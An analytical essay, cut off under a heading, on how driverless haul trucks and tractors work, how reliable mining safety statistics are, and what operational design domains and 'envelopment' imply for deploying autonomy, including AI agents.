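# What autonomous machines in mines and on farms show about deploying autonomy generally

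## How autonomous machines work in mines and on farms

An autonomous haulage system uses driverless trucks to move ore and waste rock around an open-pit mine. It includes the trucks, the maps they follow, the wireless network, the positioning equipment and the control room. The first commercial systems started work in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the US occupational safety institute NIOSH. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu supplied the Chilean trucks, which ran at Gabriela Mistral, a copper mine that belongs to the state company Codelco. Driverless tractors now do comparable work on farms.

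The trucks have a relatively good safety record, which may be due to the autonomous technology or to the controlled conditions in mines. Trucks the size of a house have run day and night for eighteen years, in dust and rain, with people driving around them. They rely on software that plans routes, sensors that detect obstacles, and brakes that act when something fails, none of which is peculiar to mining. But mine operators also built the roads for the trucks, decided who could go near them, trained everyone who did, and could halt the whole operation from one room. If these controls explain the record, it is weak evidence about machines that have to work anywhere else.

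People who credit the mine point to three conditions. First, the trucks have a narrow operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather, speed and traffic, that engineers designed an autonomous system for. Second, barriers, access rules or exclusion zones keep people and manned vehicles out of the space where a machine acts. This segregation lowers exposure, or how often a person is where a machine's failure could hurt them. Third, the mine has owner control, which means one party has authority over the environment, who enters it, how they behave and when work stops. Site-restricted autonomy is the arrangement in which an operator lets machines run autonomously only inside a bounded place that it manages.

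An AI agent is very different from the trucks. It is software in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no approval of each step. Many agents work in open-world settings, where nobody can list the contents, actors and hazards in advance. Whether the trucks are any guide to such software depends on how much of their safety comes from the trucks themselves and how much from the site.

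### One truck through one cycle

Makers differ in the details, and Hitachi Construction Machinery has published its design more fully than most. *Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization* (2018), by Hamada and Saito, two of its engineers, describes the traffic control. *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining* (2020), by Ishimoto and Hamada, describes the safety design.

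An autonomous truck needs a map before it can drive, so the mine surveys its roads and loads the result into the system. In Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system*, a description of the company's own product, the map on board each truck covers haul roads, loading areas, dumps, and refuelling and maintenance areas. The truck relies on this map, so somebody has to keep the map and the mine consistent. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* concerns a collision at a turning loop that existed in the control system but that nobody had marked on the ground.

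Fleet management software in the office gives the truck a destination, either because an operator has chosen one or because the truck is repeating a preset run. A second program, for traffic control, breaks the trip into short driving instructions. It divides the route into sections and gives each section to one truck at a time, a method Hitachi took from the railways. The truck can drive within its section without contacting the office. As it nears the end, it requests the next section, and if it doesn't get permission, it stops before the current section ends. Where two roads merge, the truck that has been given the junction goes through and the other waits.

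Permission control was borrowed because tracking every truck's position in real time quickly uses up radio capacity. Hamada and Saito estimate that a network able to serve 102 vehicles under continuous tracking could serve 175 under permission control. Screens in other vehicles show the stretch of road ahead that a truck has permission to use, which miners call its permission line.

To stay on the road, the truck tracks its position using satellite positioning and an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. The onboard computer compares this position with the mapped route and steers to correct any difference. If the truck strays from its lane, it stops. The software does not have to recognise the road visually, a task that is a large part of what makes driving hard elsewhere.

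The truck also carries radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to detect anything else in its way. Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022) describes a lidar unit in which 64 lasers fire more than a million times a second from a cylinder turning at 600 revolutions a minute. The truck slows, stops or sounds its horn depending on what the pulses hit. The company calls a mine an ideal environment for autonomous vehicles because routes and speeds are predictable, but adds that the behaviour of everything else on the road is not. Its early trucks stopped for dust nearly 200 times a day, but Caterpillar says its trucks no longer even slow down for it. Identifying an object is still harder than detecting one. A study of BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine between 2014 and 2018, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, found that the trucks there could not tell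 a vehicle without a transmitter from tumbleweed.

The excavators that load the trucks still have operators in the cab. According to Australia's Mining Monthly, this is because no manufacturer has managed to automate loading. The operator marks on a screen where the truck should stop, the system generates a path to that spot, and the truck drives itself there. The truck's lane can switch from one side of the excavator to the other as digging proceeds, which matters to anyone driving a bulldozer nearby.

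The loaded truck drives to one of three kinds of dump. It tips ore into a crusher, and it tips waste either over the edge of a bank or in heaps on flat ground (paddock dumping). It then returns for another load.

Autonomous mine trucks eventually lose their wireless signal, and how soon they then stop depends on the system. A truck on Hitachi's design can finish the section it has permission to travel and then stops because it has no new permission, whereas trucks at Jimblebar stopped as soon as they lost the network. Either way, a person may have to go out and move the truck manually. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a case in which a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, two trucks stopped as the protocol required, and the mine sent two operators to recover them. A truck that has stopped on a fault may resume by itself once the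 fault clears, so somebody must suspend it before anyone boards. Nobody had done so in this case, and both trucks drove forward as the operators tried to board.

### The control room and the people still in the pit

Mines that use autonomous trucks still employ many drivers. When Hamada and Saito calculated how many vehicles their network could carry, they assumed 2.5 manned vehicles for every autonomous truck. These were excavators, bulldozers, graders and the light vehicles that supervisors and fitters travel in. People also enter the area where machines may run in autonomous mode, which the international standard calls the "autonomous operating zone". They go in to carry out inspections, maintain and repair machines, mend roads and change shifts on the manned equipment. In Australia, the New South Wales Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) therefore warns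 mines against assuming that the zone is empty.

The site awareness system lets them do so. This equipment in manned vehicles broadcasts their position and shows drivers the autonomous trucks' planned routes. Manned vehicles have no permitted sections of their own because nobody can fix their routes in advance, so the system draws a buffer area in front of each one. When the buffer overlaps a truck's section, the driver gets a warning and the traffic control software slows or stops the truck. A vehicle without the equipment may enter only behind an escort that has it. The trucks avoid each other by keeping to their permitted sections, but avoiding manned vehicles depends partly on drivers reading a screen.

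A mixed fleet is a set of autonomous and manned vehicles working in the same area. Nearly every haulage site has one in this sense, though mining companies tend to use the term only for haul trucks. Older installations mostly kept manual haul trucks separate from autonomous ones. Newer ones mix them, often because a mine cannot convert everything at once. At one mine in Haight and Burgess-Limerick's study, the company had 82 trucks to convert, and in the meantime its system treated the manned trucks as though they were autonomous. At a new Australian coal mine, autonomous trucks carry the waste rock, manned trucks carry the coal, and both use the main haul roads.

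Controllers oversee this work from a control room, which is sometimes far from the site. Rio Tinto runs its trucks in the Pilbara, an iron ore region of Western Australia, from a centre in Perth about 1,500 kilometres away. One controller told a researcher that a single person looks after about 25 trucks on average, with one "builder" sharing the planning. Nordqvist (2026), in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*, reports that the Chinese supplier CiDi claims a much higher figure, around 100 trucks per remote operator. The two figures may not describe the same task, since watching trucks is less work than planning what they do.

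The controller does not see everything either. A controller in Perth cannot feel whether a ramp is slippery, so someone in the pit has to report it, and the controller then sets a lower speed for that stretch. Workers in light vehicles also lock parts of the digital map to keep trucks out while people are working there. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that no single person has all the information needed to understand the situation. That information is spread across trucks, screens, controllers and field crews, so they have to keep exchanging it.

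Hitachi's safety design explicitly depends on the mine as well as the manufacturer. Ishimoto and Hamada describe four layers of protection. The mine supplies two, one consisting of site rules and training and the other of physical barriers and signs. The manufacturer supplies the other two. One consists of the ordinary control functions already described, such as permissions, route tracking and obstacle detection. The other is a small set of safety-only functions that run on a separate radio system, so that a fault in the main software cannot disable them. These functions slow a truck when a manned vehicle comes close and let a person in that vehicle stop the truck remotely.

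The engineers designed the manufacturer's two layers assuming that the mine's two layers were working, and they say that the system's own functions cannot ensure safety alone. Their statement supports the view that the site deserves much of the credit for safety. But the separate stop circuit is part of the machine's engineering, and that kind of independent check could also be used outside mines.

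### A driverless tractor

A tractor has a simpler job, mainly because a field has little traffic. The farmer first records the boundary of the field and marks any obstacles inside it, such as a pond or a power pole. Software then plans parallel passes to suit the width of the implement, with turns at each end. The tractor follows each pass using satellite positioning, with a correction signal that reduces the error to a few centimetres. Many farmers already knew this kind of guidance from steering systems that work with a driver in the seat.

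Tractors can now work without a driver on board. Someone brings the tractor to the field, starts the job and supervises it from a phone or computer, perhaps while doing something else. Cameras, radar or lidar monitor the area around the tractor. When they detect an obstacle, the tractor stops and sends an alert, usually with pictures, and the supervisor decides whether to let it continue or go out and look. Farms normally have neither traffic control nor staff vehicles that broadcast their positions.

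Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021), written with the machinery trade association and a society for precision agriculture, acknowledges a mining code as one of its models. That mining code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, divides responsibility between those who build a system and those who operate it. Operators have to assess the site, write the work procedures, and train everyone there in the hazards. A mining company has departments for this, but on a farm one family may have to do it all.

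### How many machines there are

In April 2026, Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck of the largest class, a 290-tonne-capacity model, at Barrick's Nevada Gold Mines (Power Progress, *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone*, 2026). Komatsu says its customers have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material with its autonomous system since 2008.

Chinese suppliers started later and now report larger fleets. CiDi claims more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, most of them in China. EACON Mining Technology reports a total of over 2,500 trucks in its July press release, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). The project it announces has only six trucks, converted Komatsus that work at a gold mine without safety drivers and so far only by day.

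The three suppliers' figures add up to about 5,200 trucks, not counting Caterpillar's. Outside estimates are lower, but also older. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a consultancy's count of 1,070 trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. McNinch's undated NIOSH slides, *Machine Situation Awareness (MSA)*, give more than 2,000, or about 3.5% of the haul trucks active worldwide. Growth must explain some of the gap. Differences in counting may also explain some of it, since a truck that a company has "automated" or "commissioned" may not be at work today, and the suppliers do not all count the same sizes of truck.

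Mines have adopted driverless trucks very unevenly. Nordqvist cites a Reuters estimate that roughly 10% of mining trucks in China are driverless, while at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia the share is about 90%. Most driverless trucks still work in large open-pit mines, where one company owns the roads and the trucks repeat the same routes all day.

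## What the mining safety record shows

Mining companies' and suppliers' figures on the safety of driverless trucks count at least five kinds of event, though the companies and suppliers speak of a single safety record. Deaths are the most serious and the rarest. Lost-time injuries keep a worker off the job for at least a shift. Collisions count whether or not they hurt anyone, and near misses are events that could have ended in a collision or an injury but didn't. The broadest count includes everything staff log in a mine's incident database, even a truck drifting out of its lane on an empty road.

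How safe driverless trucks look depends almost entirely on which events are counted. They look excellent on deaths and injuries, much better than manual trucks on collisions and near misses, and only slightly better on all logged incidents.

### Deaths and lost-time injuries

The boldest claims come from industry. OpenAutonomy's *When Robots Collide* (2025), an article on a trade website, reports Caterpillar's figure of no lost-time injuries in 90 million miles driven by more than 550 autonomous trucks. It also says that large operators, including BHP, Rio Tinto and Fortescue, have hauled billions of tonnes with none of the deaths that used to occur in mining. The injury figure is the manufacturer's own, and the article gives no count of mines, hours or years for the claim about deaths.

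That claim may well be true of the companies it names. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe no death among the automation incidents they found in Western Australia's public records, and many of the world's driverless trucks work there. The claim is much weaker when applied to the whole world, because Chinese suppliers now report the largest fleets and none of the studies that compare driverless with manual trucks includes Chinese incidents. The evidence supports only "no known deaths", since news of a death at a Chinese quarry might never have reached the people who repeat the claim.

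Caterpillar's 90 million miles without a lost-time injury give an upper bound of about one such injury per 30 million miles, at 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the bound at about 3/N when there are no injuries in N miles. If injuries occur independently at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). A fleet that averages three injuries over 90 million miles would therefore have about a 5% chance of having none. The bound also assumes that Caterpillar's count is complete, and it applies only to mines like those where its trucks have run.

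The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on the death rate of driverless trucks, but that limit is less reassuring because deaths involving manual haul trucks are also rare. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022, World Safety Journal) cites a government count of five fatal haul truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. At that rate, the state would have no deaths in about two years out of three, even without driverless trucks. A driverless fleet as large as the state's fleet in those years would need nearly eight years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer. Western Australia's driverless fleet started small in 2008, so its early years without a death are weak evidence that it is safer.

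A count of zero deaths from autonomy also depends on which accidents people attribute to it. AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle* reports that a loaded autonomous truck at Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine moved during maintenance and crushed the service vehicle parked beside it. An electrician had been working on the truck. Nobody was hurt, and early reports attributed the movement to something other than autonomous or remote operation. If the electrician had been killed, the industry could still have claimed that autonomy had killed no one, even though the death involved an autonomous truck.

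Fortescue made a similar distinction in 2019, after a truck at its Christmas Creek mine lost its Wi-Fi connection, regained it, and reversed into a parked truck. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree, because there was clearly some kind of communications error between the truck and the control room. The usual definition of an autonomous haulage system includes its wireless network, so by that definition the system failed.

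Some workers have also narrowly escaped serious injury. In May 2024, five workers were repairing a broken-down locomotive on Rio Tinto's railway south of Karratha when a mayday call warned that an automated ore train was about to hit the rear of the stationary train. They evacuated in time, according to Australian Mining Review's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry*. The two operators in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, whose trucks drove off as they tried to board, were also unhurt. Neither event would appear in a count of injuries, and the railway incident would also be missing from a record that covers only haul trucks.

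### Collisions and near misses

Collisions and near misses are common enough to allow comparisons between driverless and manual trucks. The largest gap comes from Rio Tinto, which supplied Haight and Burgess-Limerick with figures of about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and about 2.76 at its manual sites.

A tenfold difference is too large to dismiss, but it comes from comparing different mines. About half of Rio Tinto's surface sites use autonomous haulage, and most of those are in Australia, so the company is partly comparing Australian mines with mines elsewhere, which may have different roads, weather, training and reporting habits. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn of this themselves. Companies also don't choose which mines to automate at random. Driverless trucks need well-built haul roads, so a mine that converts may improve its roads, which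 would help human drivers too.

The autonomous rate is probably based on very few events as well. At 0.27 per million hours, 200 trucks each running 6,000 hours a year would have about one near miss every three years. Unless Rio Tinto pooled many years of driving, one or two extra events would change the rate noticeably.

Near-miss counts also depend on people reporting them. In slides on collision avoidance in New South Wales mines, Margetts (2023) tells the industry to accept that near misses are significantly under-reported across all sectors. This may make driverless trucks look worse than they are, because a near miss between two human drivers goes uncounted if neither reports it, while an autonomous truck can record its own. In one Western Australian case from 2018, a light vehicle cut across an intersection less than ten metres from an autonomous truck, which braked and stopped. The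 driver didn't report it, and the mine learned of it from the truck's recording.

The same case is a reason to interpret the absence of deaths cautiously. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, and they think someone could plausibly die if a driver did the same on a day when the truck lost traction.

BHP also reported safety improvements in a 2022 speech quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick. The company said autonomous trucks at Jimblebar had led to 75% fewer collision incidents than at its non-autonomous mines, which again compares one mine with others. It also said potentially fatal events across its Western Australian iron ore division fell 65% between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. But that division included mines with manual trucks, and BHP credited both automation and a separate anti-collision programme for mobile equipment.

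AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to 'eliminate' fatalities* quotes a larger number from BHP's chief technical officer, who said that near misses with the potential to kill fell by 90% where the company automated trucks at Jimblebar and Newman. A fall at the same mines would be better evidence than a difference between mines, because much about a site stays the same. But the article gives no dates, counts or definition of these near misses, so readers cannot tell what BHP compared.

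Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions*. They simulated an open-pit mine with a fully manual fleet, with a fleet in which 20% of the trucks were autonomous, and with a fully autonomous fleet. Collisions were about 92% less likely with the fully autonomous fleet than with the manual one. But the researchers had assumed most of this at the start. They attributed 85% of truck accidents to human error, so they cut the mixed fleet's accident rate by 17% before running the simulation. For the fully autonomous fleet, they set the rate to 1% of the historical one. The model may be useful for finding dangerous places on a mine's road network, such as busy intersections, but it cannot confirm that real driverless trucks collide less often.

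The company figures probably do reflect a real reduction. Two rival companies report large improvements, and staff reported safety benefits at every mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick studied, whatever the equipment. The traffic control software, which keeps autonomous trucks apart, is also an obvious mechanism. But no published comparison separates the trucks' effect from that of the mines they work in, so it is unclear how much of the 75% or 90% improvement is due to the trucks.

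### Every logged incident at one mine

The most detailed comparison, by Pascoe and colleagues, covers one Western Australian mine as it converted from manual to driverless trucks. They do not name the mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as Jimblebar. Pascoe and colleagues read 1,223 of the incident reports in the mine's database for the financial years 2014 to 2018 to establish whether a truck was involved, who or what was driving, and what had gone wrong. They found 998 truck incidents, 566 with manual trucks and 432 with driverless ones.

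Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, only about 10% fewer than the 968 for manual trucks. Even that difference could be due to chance, since the 95% range, assuming incidents are independent, runs from about 21% fewer incidents for driverless trucks to 1% more.

The kinds of incident changed a lot, which the total does not show. The table below groups some of the categories in the World Safety Journal article. The rates are calculated from the article's totals, which imply about 585,000 hours of manual driving and 499,000 of driverless driving.

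| Type of incident | Manual trucks: number (per million hours) | Driverless trucks: number (per million hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 (233) | 3 (6) |
| Contact with another machine | 135 (231) | 33 (66) |
| Haul truck failing to give way to another vehicle | 74 (127) | None between haul trucks |
| Truck sliding or leaving its lane | 20 (34) | 190 (381) |
| Detection of a possible collision | No such category | 135 (271) |
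| All incidents, including types not shown | 566 (968) | 432 (866) |

Injuries fell by about 97% per hour of driving, which is the best evidence in the record that driverless haulage protects people. The drivers' injuries were mainly to backs, necks and shoulders, and came from sitting for long periods in trucks that shook on rough roads and jolted when an excavator dropped rock into them. Removing the driver prevents these injuries however well or badly the computer drives.

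The trucks' own driving also seems to have improved in some ways. The hourly rate of contact with other machines fell by roughly 70%, although the categories for the two kinds of truck do not match exactly. Haul trucks never failed to give way to one another after the change, as one would expect under traffic control. The technology can fairly be credited with these gains.

The driverless trucks also left their assigned lane in 190 cases, often after losing the network, meeting a wet road or braking suddenly for an object. Human drivers rarely did this, or at least nobody recorded it. Part of the difference must come from detection, because a computer checks whether a driverless truck stays in an exact lane, whereas a manual truck can drift a metre to one side without anyone filing a report. But some of the driverless trucks were sliding, so not every breach was trivial. A breach does far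 less harm on a road with nobody nearby than beside other traffic. The mine had many machine errors and few injuries, which is what one would expect if conditions at the site kept many of the errors from hurting anyone.

The counts are also hard to compare across companies. The rate of 271 detections of a possible collision per million driverless hours is about a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate of near misses at its autonomous sites. Differences in driving cannot explain a gap that large, so the two mining companies are almost certainly using different thresholds for what to count.

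The mine's filing system could also distort the record. When the researchers first searched the database for health and safety incidents, some driverless truck incidents they already knew about were missing. Staff had filed a significant share of them under "financial" impact, and adding that category to the search turned up more. The label makes some sense, because a driverless truck that damages itself costs money and hurts no one. But if other mines do the same, a company that counts only safety incidents will make automation look better than it was. The published versions of BHP's 75% and 90% figures do not contain enough detail to rule this out.

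### Two sets of figures from the same study

Haight and Burgess-Limerick take a much more favourable result from this article, reporting that the mine's incident rate fell from 590 per million hours to 51. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, repeat the result as a decline of more than 90% and cite it as an example of the lower collision risk of driverless trucks.

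Both sets of figures are in the original. The fall from 590 to 51 is for the whole site between the first and last years, with manual and driverless trucks combined. The figures of 968 and 866 compare the two kinds of truck over the full period, so they need not match the first pair.

The site rates in the World Safety Journal article are inconsistent. The yearly rates are 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, but the rate for the full period is 921. A full-period rate is an average of the yearly rates, weighted by hours, so it has to lie between the lowest and the highest of them.

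The figure for the last year is the hardest to believe. The article's totals imply about 1.08 million truck hours over all five years. The article also shows driverless incidents increasing as manual ones declined. If they rose every year, at least 87 of the 432 happened in the last one. At 51 incidents per million hours, 87 incidents would take 1.7 million hours, well over the five-year total. About 195 trucks would have had to run every hour of that year, and according to the article, the entire Pilbara has only a little more than 350 driverless trucks.

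The yearly rates and the overall rates must therefore be based on different hours or different incidents, and it is unclear from the published figures which. The comparison of 968 with 866 is consistent with the article's incident counts and total hours, but the 90% fall is not, and it should carry little weight until someone explains it. Even if the 90% figure were correct, it would show only that the mine became safer while it was converting its trucks, and other things may have improved in those years. The site rate rose by almost half in the second year before it began to fall.

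### What reaches the public

The public record of incidents is sparse, although OpenAutonomy praises the industry for documenting and sharing every one, however minor. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident data internationally and found detailed information only in Australia. Their main source was a Western Australian database of short summaries, in which they found 61 incidents involving automated mining equipment between January 2010 and May 2021. Haul trucks accounted for 53 and drill rigs for eight.

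In 18 of the truck incidents in these summaries, a manned vehicle entered the path that an autonomous truck had permission to use, and seven of those ended in a collision. In another ten, trucks lost traction on wet roads. The database doesn't record how many hours the trucks operated, so it can't be used to calculate an incident rate, and not every entry is evidence against automation. Lightning struck one truck, blowing out a tyre and damaging the empty cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that this would be better described as a serious accident that automation avoided.

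The public summaries also leave out most incidents. Jimblebar alone logged 432 driverless truck incidents in five financial years, about eight times the number in the summaries for the whole state over more than eleven years. Most of the 432 were probably too minor to report to a regulator. Still, nobody outside the company could have learned from the public record how often the trucks made mistakes.

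Other places provide less evidence. In Queensland, a truck in autonomous mode reversed into an excavator when communications returned after an outage. The excavator's operator was climbing back into the cab at the time. Australia's Mining Monthly could say only that, as far as it could determine, no such collision had happened in Australia before. In the United States, Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 mining incidents from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment, but this means very little without the number of automated machines in use at the time.

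Researchers have been slow to study the safety of autonomous mining machines. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis from Curtin University, is by its own account the first evaluation of its kind. It appeared twelve years after the first commercial driverless trucks started work. MSHRAC, the committee that advises NIOSH on mine safety research, has recommended that the institute track how far each part of the industry has automated and measure the effect on health and safety.

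More recent publications add little to the comparison. The 2024 white paper by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues repeats the Jimblebar and Rio Tinto results, and the collision rates in the 2025 simulation come largely from its assumptions. The main comparisons from working mines therefore describe conditions in 2023 or earlier and come mostly from two large companies in Western Australia. Many of the trucks now in service are newer than that and run in Chinese quarries and coal mines, where their safety record may be better or worse.

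## Narrow operating domains

At Jimblebar, driverless trucks never failed to give way to one another, but per hour of driving they slid or left their lane about eleven times as often as manual trucks. Closer recording explains part of that increase. The rest is consistent with the trucks handling conditions that the mine holds constant, such as the route, better than conditions that change on their own, such as the grip of the road.

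Engineers write these conditions down in the operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from J3016, a driving automation standard from the engineering body SAE International. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Shakeri (2024) quotes this definition in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, but objects that the standard doesn't define "operating condition" and offers a more exact account.

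In that account, attributes such as road type and vehicle speed describe a vehicle's surroundings, and each has a range of possible values. All the possible combinations of values make up the operational domain. The ODD is the part of that domain in which engineers designed the vehicle to operate safely. They define the ODD with a specification, a finite list of statements that must all be true at once. Shakeri's example requires that the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. A specification for a haul truck might require that the road is on the map, the network is connected, every manned vehicle nearby has a transmitter, and the speed suits the road's grip.

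The specification stays the same while the truck's situation changes from second to second. Shakeri uses the term "current operational domain" for the values at the vehicle's present time and place. The truck is inside its ODD only while those values make every statement in the specification true. On the simplest reading, a specification that doesn't mention an attribute permits any value of it. If engineers left out road grip, an icy ramp would count as inside the ODD.

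The ODD is also distinct from the machine's capabilities, as Osborne and Hawkins explain in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. Detecting objects and planning a path are capabilities, while the light, the weather and the objects themselves belong to the domain. Engineers find the limits by testing the capabilities against conditions in the domain. Osborne and Hawkins did this for an office robot that delivers small packages, using objects its sensors might miss: a cardboard box, a chair on castors and a transparent container. No single sensor detected all three in every kind of light.

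Engineers may specify the wrong operating limits for a machine when part of it has learned from data. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that people list fog and rain as limits because humans find them difficult, but a learned component may have trouble with something else. In their example, an image recognition program labelled street art on a building as a bus. Mines have had a milder version of this problem. Caterpillar's early autonomous trucks kept stopping for dust that a human driver would probably have driven through.

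An operational design domain (ODD) covers operating conditions as well as location. A geofence limits only where the truck can go, and grip, visibility and network coverage can all change at a spot well inside it.

### What a mine can and cannot fix

A mining company chooses many of these values before its trucks start driving. The table lists the main ones and what can still change after they are chosen.

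| Condition | What the mine fixes in advance | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Surveyed roads, loading areas and dumps | Digging moves the loading areas, and the map may stop matching the ground |
| Speed | A limit for each stretch of road | The safe speed falls when the road gets wet |
| Other vehicles | Permitted types, with transmitters | Where their drivers go |
| Road | Width, gradient and the banks along the edge | Mud, ice, ruts and fallen rock |
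| Network | Equipment positioned to cover the roads | Equipment fails |
| Weather | Nothing | Rain, snow, fog and dust |

Each condition that a mine fixes cuts the number of situations engineers have to design and test for. If ten attributes matter and each can take four values, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. If the mine fixes six of the attributes, only 4⁴, or 256, remain. Real attributes are less tidy, but fixing them still reduces the number of situations, and this is the best argument for crediting the narrow domain with the trucks' record. For example, traffic control software makes haul trucks give way, but it can do so reliably because every haul truck on the system follows a mapped road.

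The combinations that remain are still difficult, though. *Scenarios Engineering driven Autonomous Transportation in Open-Pit Mines* (2024) describes the open pit as an unstructured environment where blizzards, sandstorms and heavy rain degrade the trucks' perception. Frequent misdetections can then lead to unpredictable driving commands. Caterpillar's more favourable description of mines was about their routes and speeds.

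The mining industry has also tried to list the encounters that a machine must handle. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) uses one such list, PR-5A, as a model for defining off-road domains. EMESRT, a mining industry group concerned with the safety of earth-moving equipment, produced PR-5A for collision avoidance systems. Its scenarios include tailgating, blind approaches, congested zones and pedestrians entering the area. In each scenario, developers can test whether a system detects the danger, warns the driver and intervenes. Farms could use a similar list, because a farmer can fix the boundary of a field and the passes across it but not the mud or the height of the crop.

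### Envelopment

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) extended the term, saying that people envelop part of the world when they reshape it so that a machine with limited abilities can succeed there. A dishwasher has its own envelope, a closed box, and manufacturers build factories around their robots. Floridi thought that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because anyone had produced real machine intelligence. Computers have improved enormously since 2011, but his explanation fits the first haul trucks, which followed surveyed roads that their owners had mapped.

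Floridi also worried that people would adjust to their machines. This has happened in mines, where drivers of manned vehicles carry transmitters and watch screens to keep clear of the autonomous trucks.

Floridi treated envelopment as a condition for a machine to succeed. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, makes it a condition for people to accept the machine at all. He argues that a machine whose reasoning nobody can explain may still be acceptable, provided that people know enough to put an envelope around it. They need to know:

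- its training data, meaning the examples it learned from
- its boundaries, physical or virtual, which determine the situations it can meet
- its inputs, meaning the combined data from all its sensors
- its function, or what it is for
- its outputs, meaning everything it can do.

An autonomous haul truck's job is to move ore, and its outputs are steering, acceleration and braking. The more dangerous a system's outputs are, the more people must know about its inputs. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could receive live video from all over the world and would still only produce a legal move. A haul truck can crush a car, so people need to limit the situations it encounters.

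Robbins admits that it is hard to say what counts as the machine, since a vehicle contains many algorithms that use one another's outputs. He proposes judging both the whole vehicle, as its users experience it, and each component. In a mine, the whole system has to include the network and the control room.

Robbins's list covers what people should know before they use a machine, and he accepts that knowledge alone does not prevent harm. An open-pit mine, unlike the inside of a dishwasher, is exposed to the weather. Its operators know that it sometimes rains, but they also need to find out in time that a particular ramp has just become slippery.

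### Rain, snow and ice

In March 2019, two autonomous trucks collided at Jimblebar as a fast-moving weather system crossed the mine. According to ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*, BHP told the state regulator that an unloaded truck had lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The unloaded truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at about 27 km/h. BHP had procedures for restricting speed but had not applied them because the weather arrived so suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice to make sure the site had adequate controls while the investigation continued.

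The rain made the trucks unfit to drive that road at normal speed, though nothing on the map had changed. A lower speed might have made them fit again, so the relevant limit depended on both speed and grip.

It is unclear how precisely anyone had written that limit down. The code of practice from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum gives examples of controls, including stopping work in adverse weather, changing the route and reducing speed. The trade website Mining Technology noted after the collision that the code gave no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general line about suspending operations. A computer cannot check whether weather is "adverse" unless someone supplies a threshold. Engineers can set more exact limits. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) specifies a minimum friction coefficient of 0.15 for a car on German motorways,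 along with limits on temperature and wind.

Such slides are common. Loss of traction on wet roads accounts for about a fifth of the haul truck incidents in Western Australia's public summaries. At Jimblebar, 44% of the driverless truck incidents involved a truck sliding or leaving its lane, although some of those trucks drifted without sliding.

Mines in British Columbia also have to deal with winter. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for 22 to 28 December lists five slides by autonomous trucks. All five ended up in the oncoming lane, one after sliding about 123 metres. In mid-January, the government reported that an empty autonomous truck slid down a ramp, hit the bank at the edge, spun right round and struck another autonomous truck. The summary for 16 to 22 February lists another truck that spun out on a ramp and slid backwards. The following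 week's summary lists five more slides, including one by a loaded truck that spun 180 degrees and slid about 75 metres.

Seven of that winter's weekly summaries list 18 slides by autonomous trucks and at least 11 by haul trucks not labeled autonomous. These counts cannot show which kind of truck slides more often, because the summaries don't give fleet sizes or hours driven.

The incident summaries suggest that the road is much of the problem. An autonomous truck travelling at about 17 km/h slid some 25 metres before hitting cable arches, according to the summary for the week of New Year. In the December summary, a truck not labelled as autonomous slid the same distance from about 12 km/h. In a November case, an autonomous truck slid outside a workshop, and when a person took control and tried to move it, it slid backwards more than 80 metres into a bank.

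These trucks stayed inside the mine but, by any sensible definition, left their operating domain. The domain limit did not stop them from crossing into the oncoming lane, though in most cases no vehicle was approaching.

### Detecting the exit

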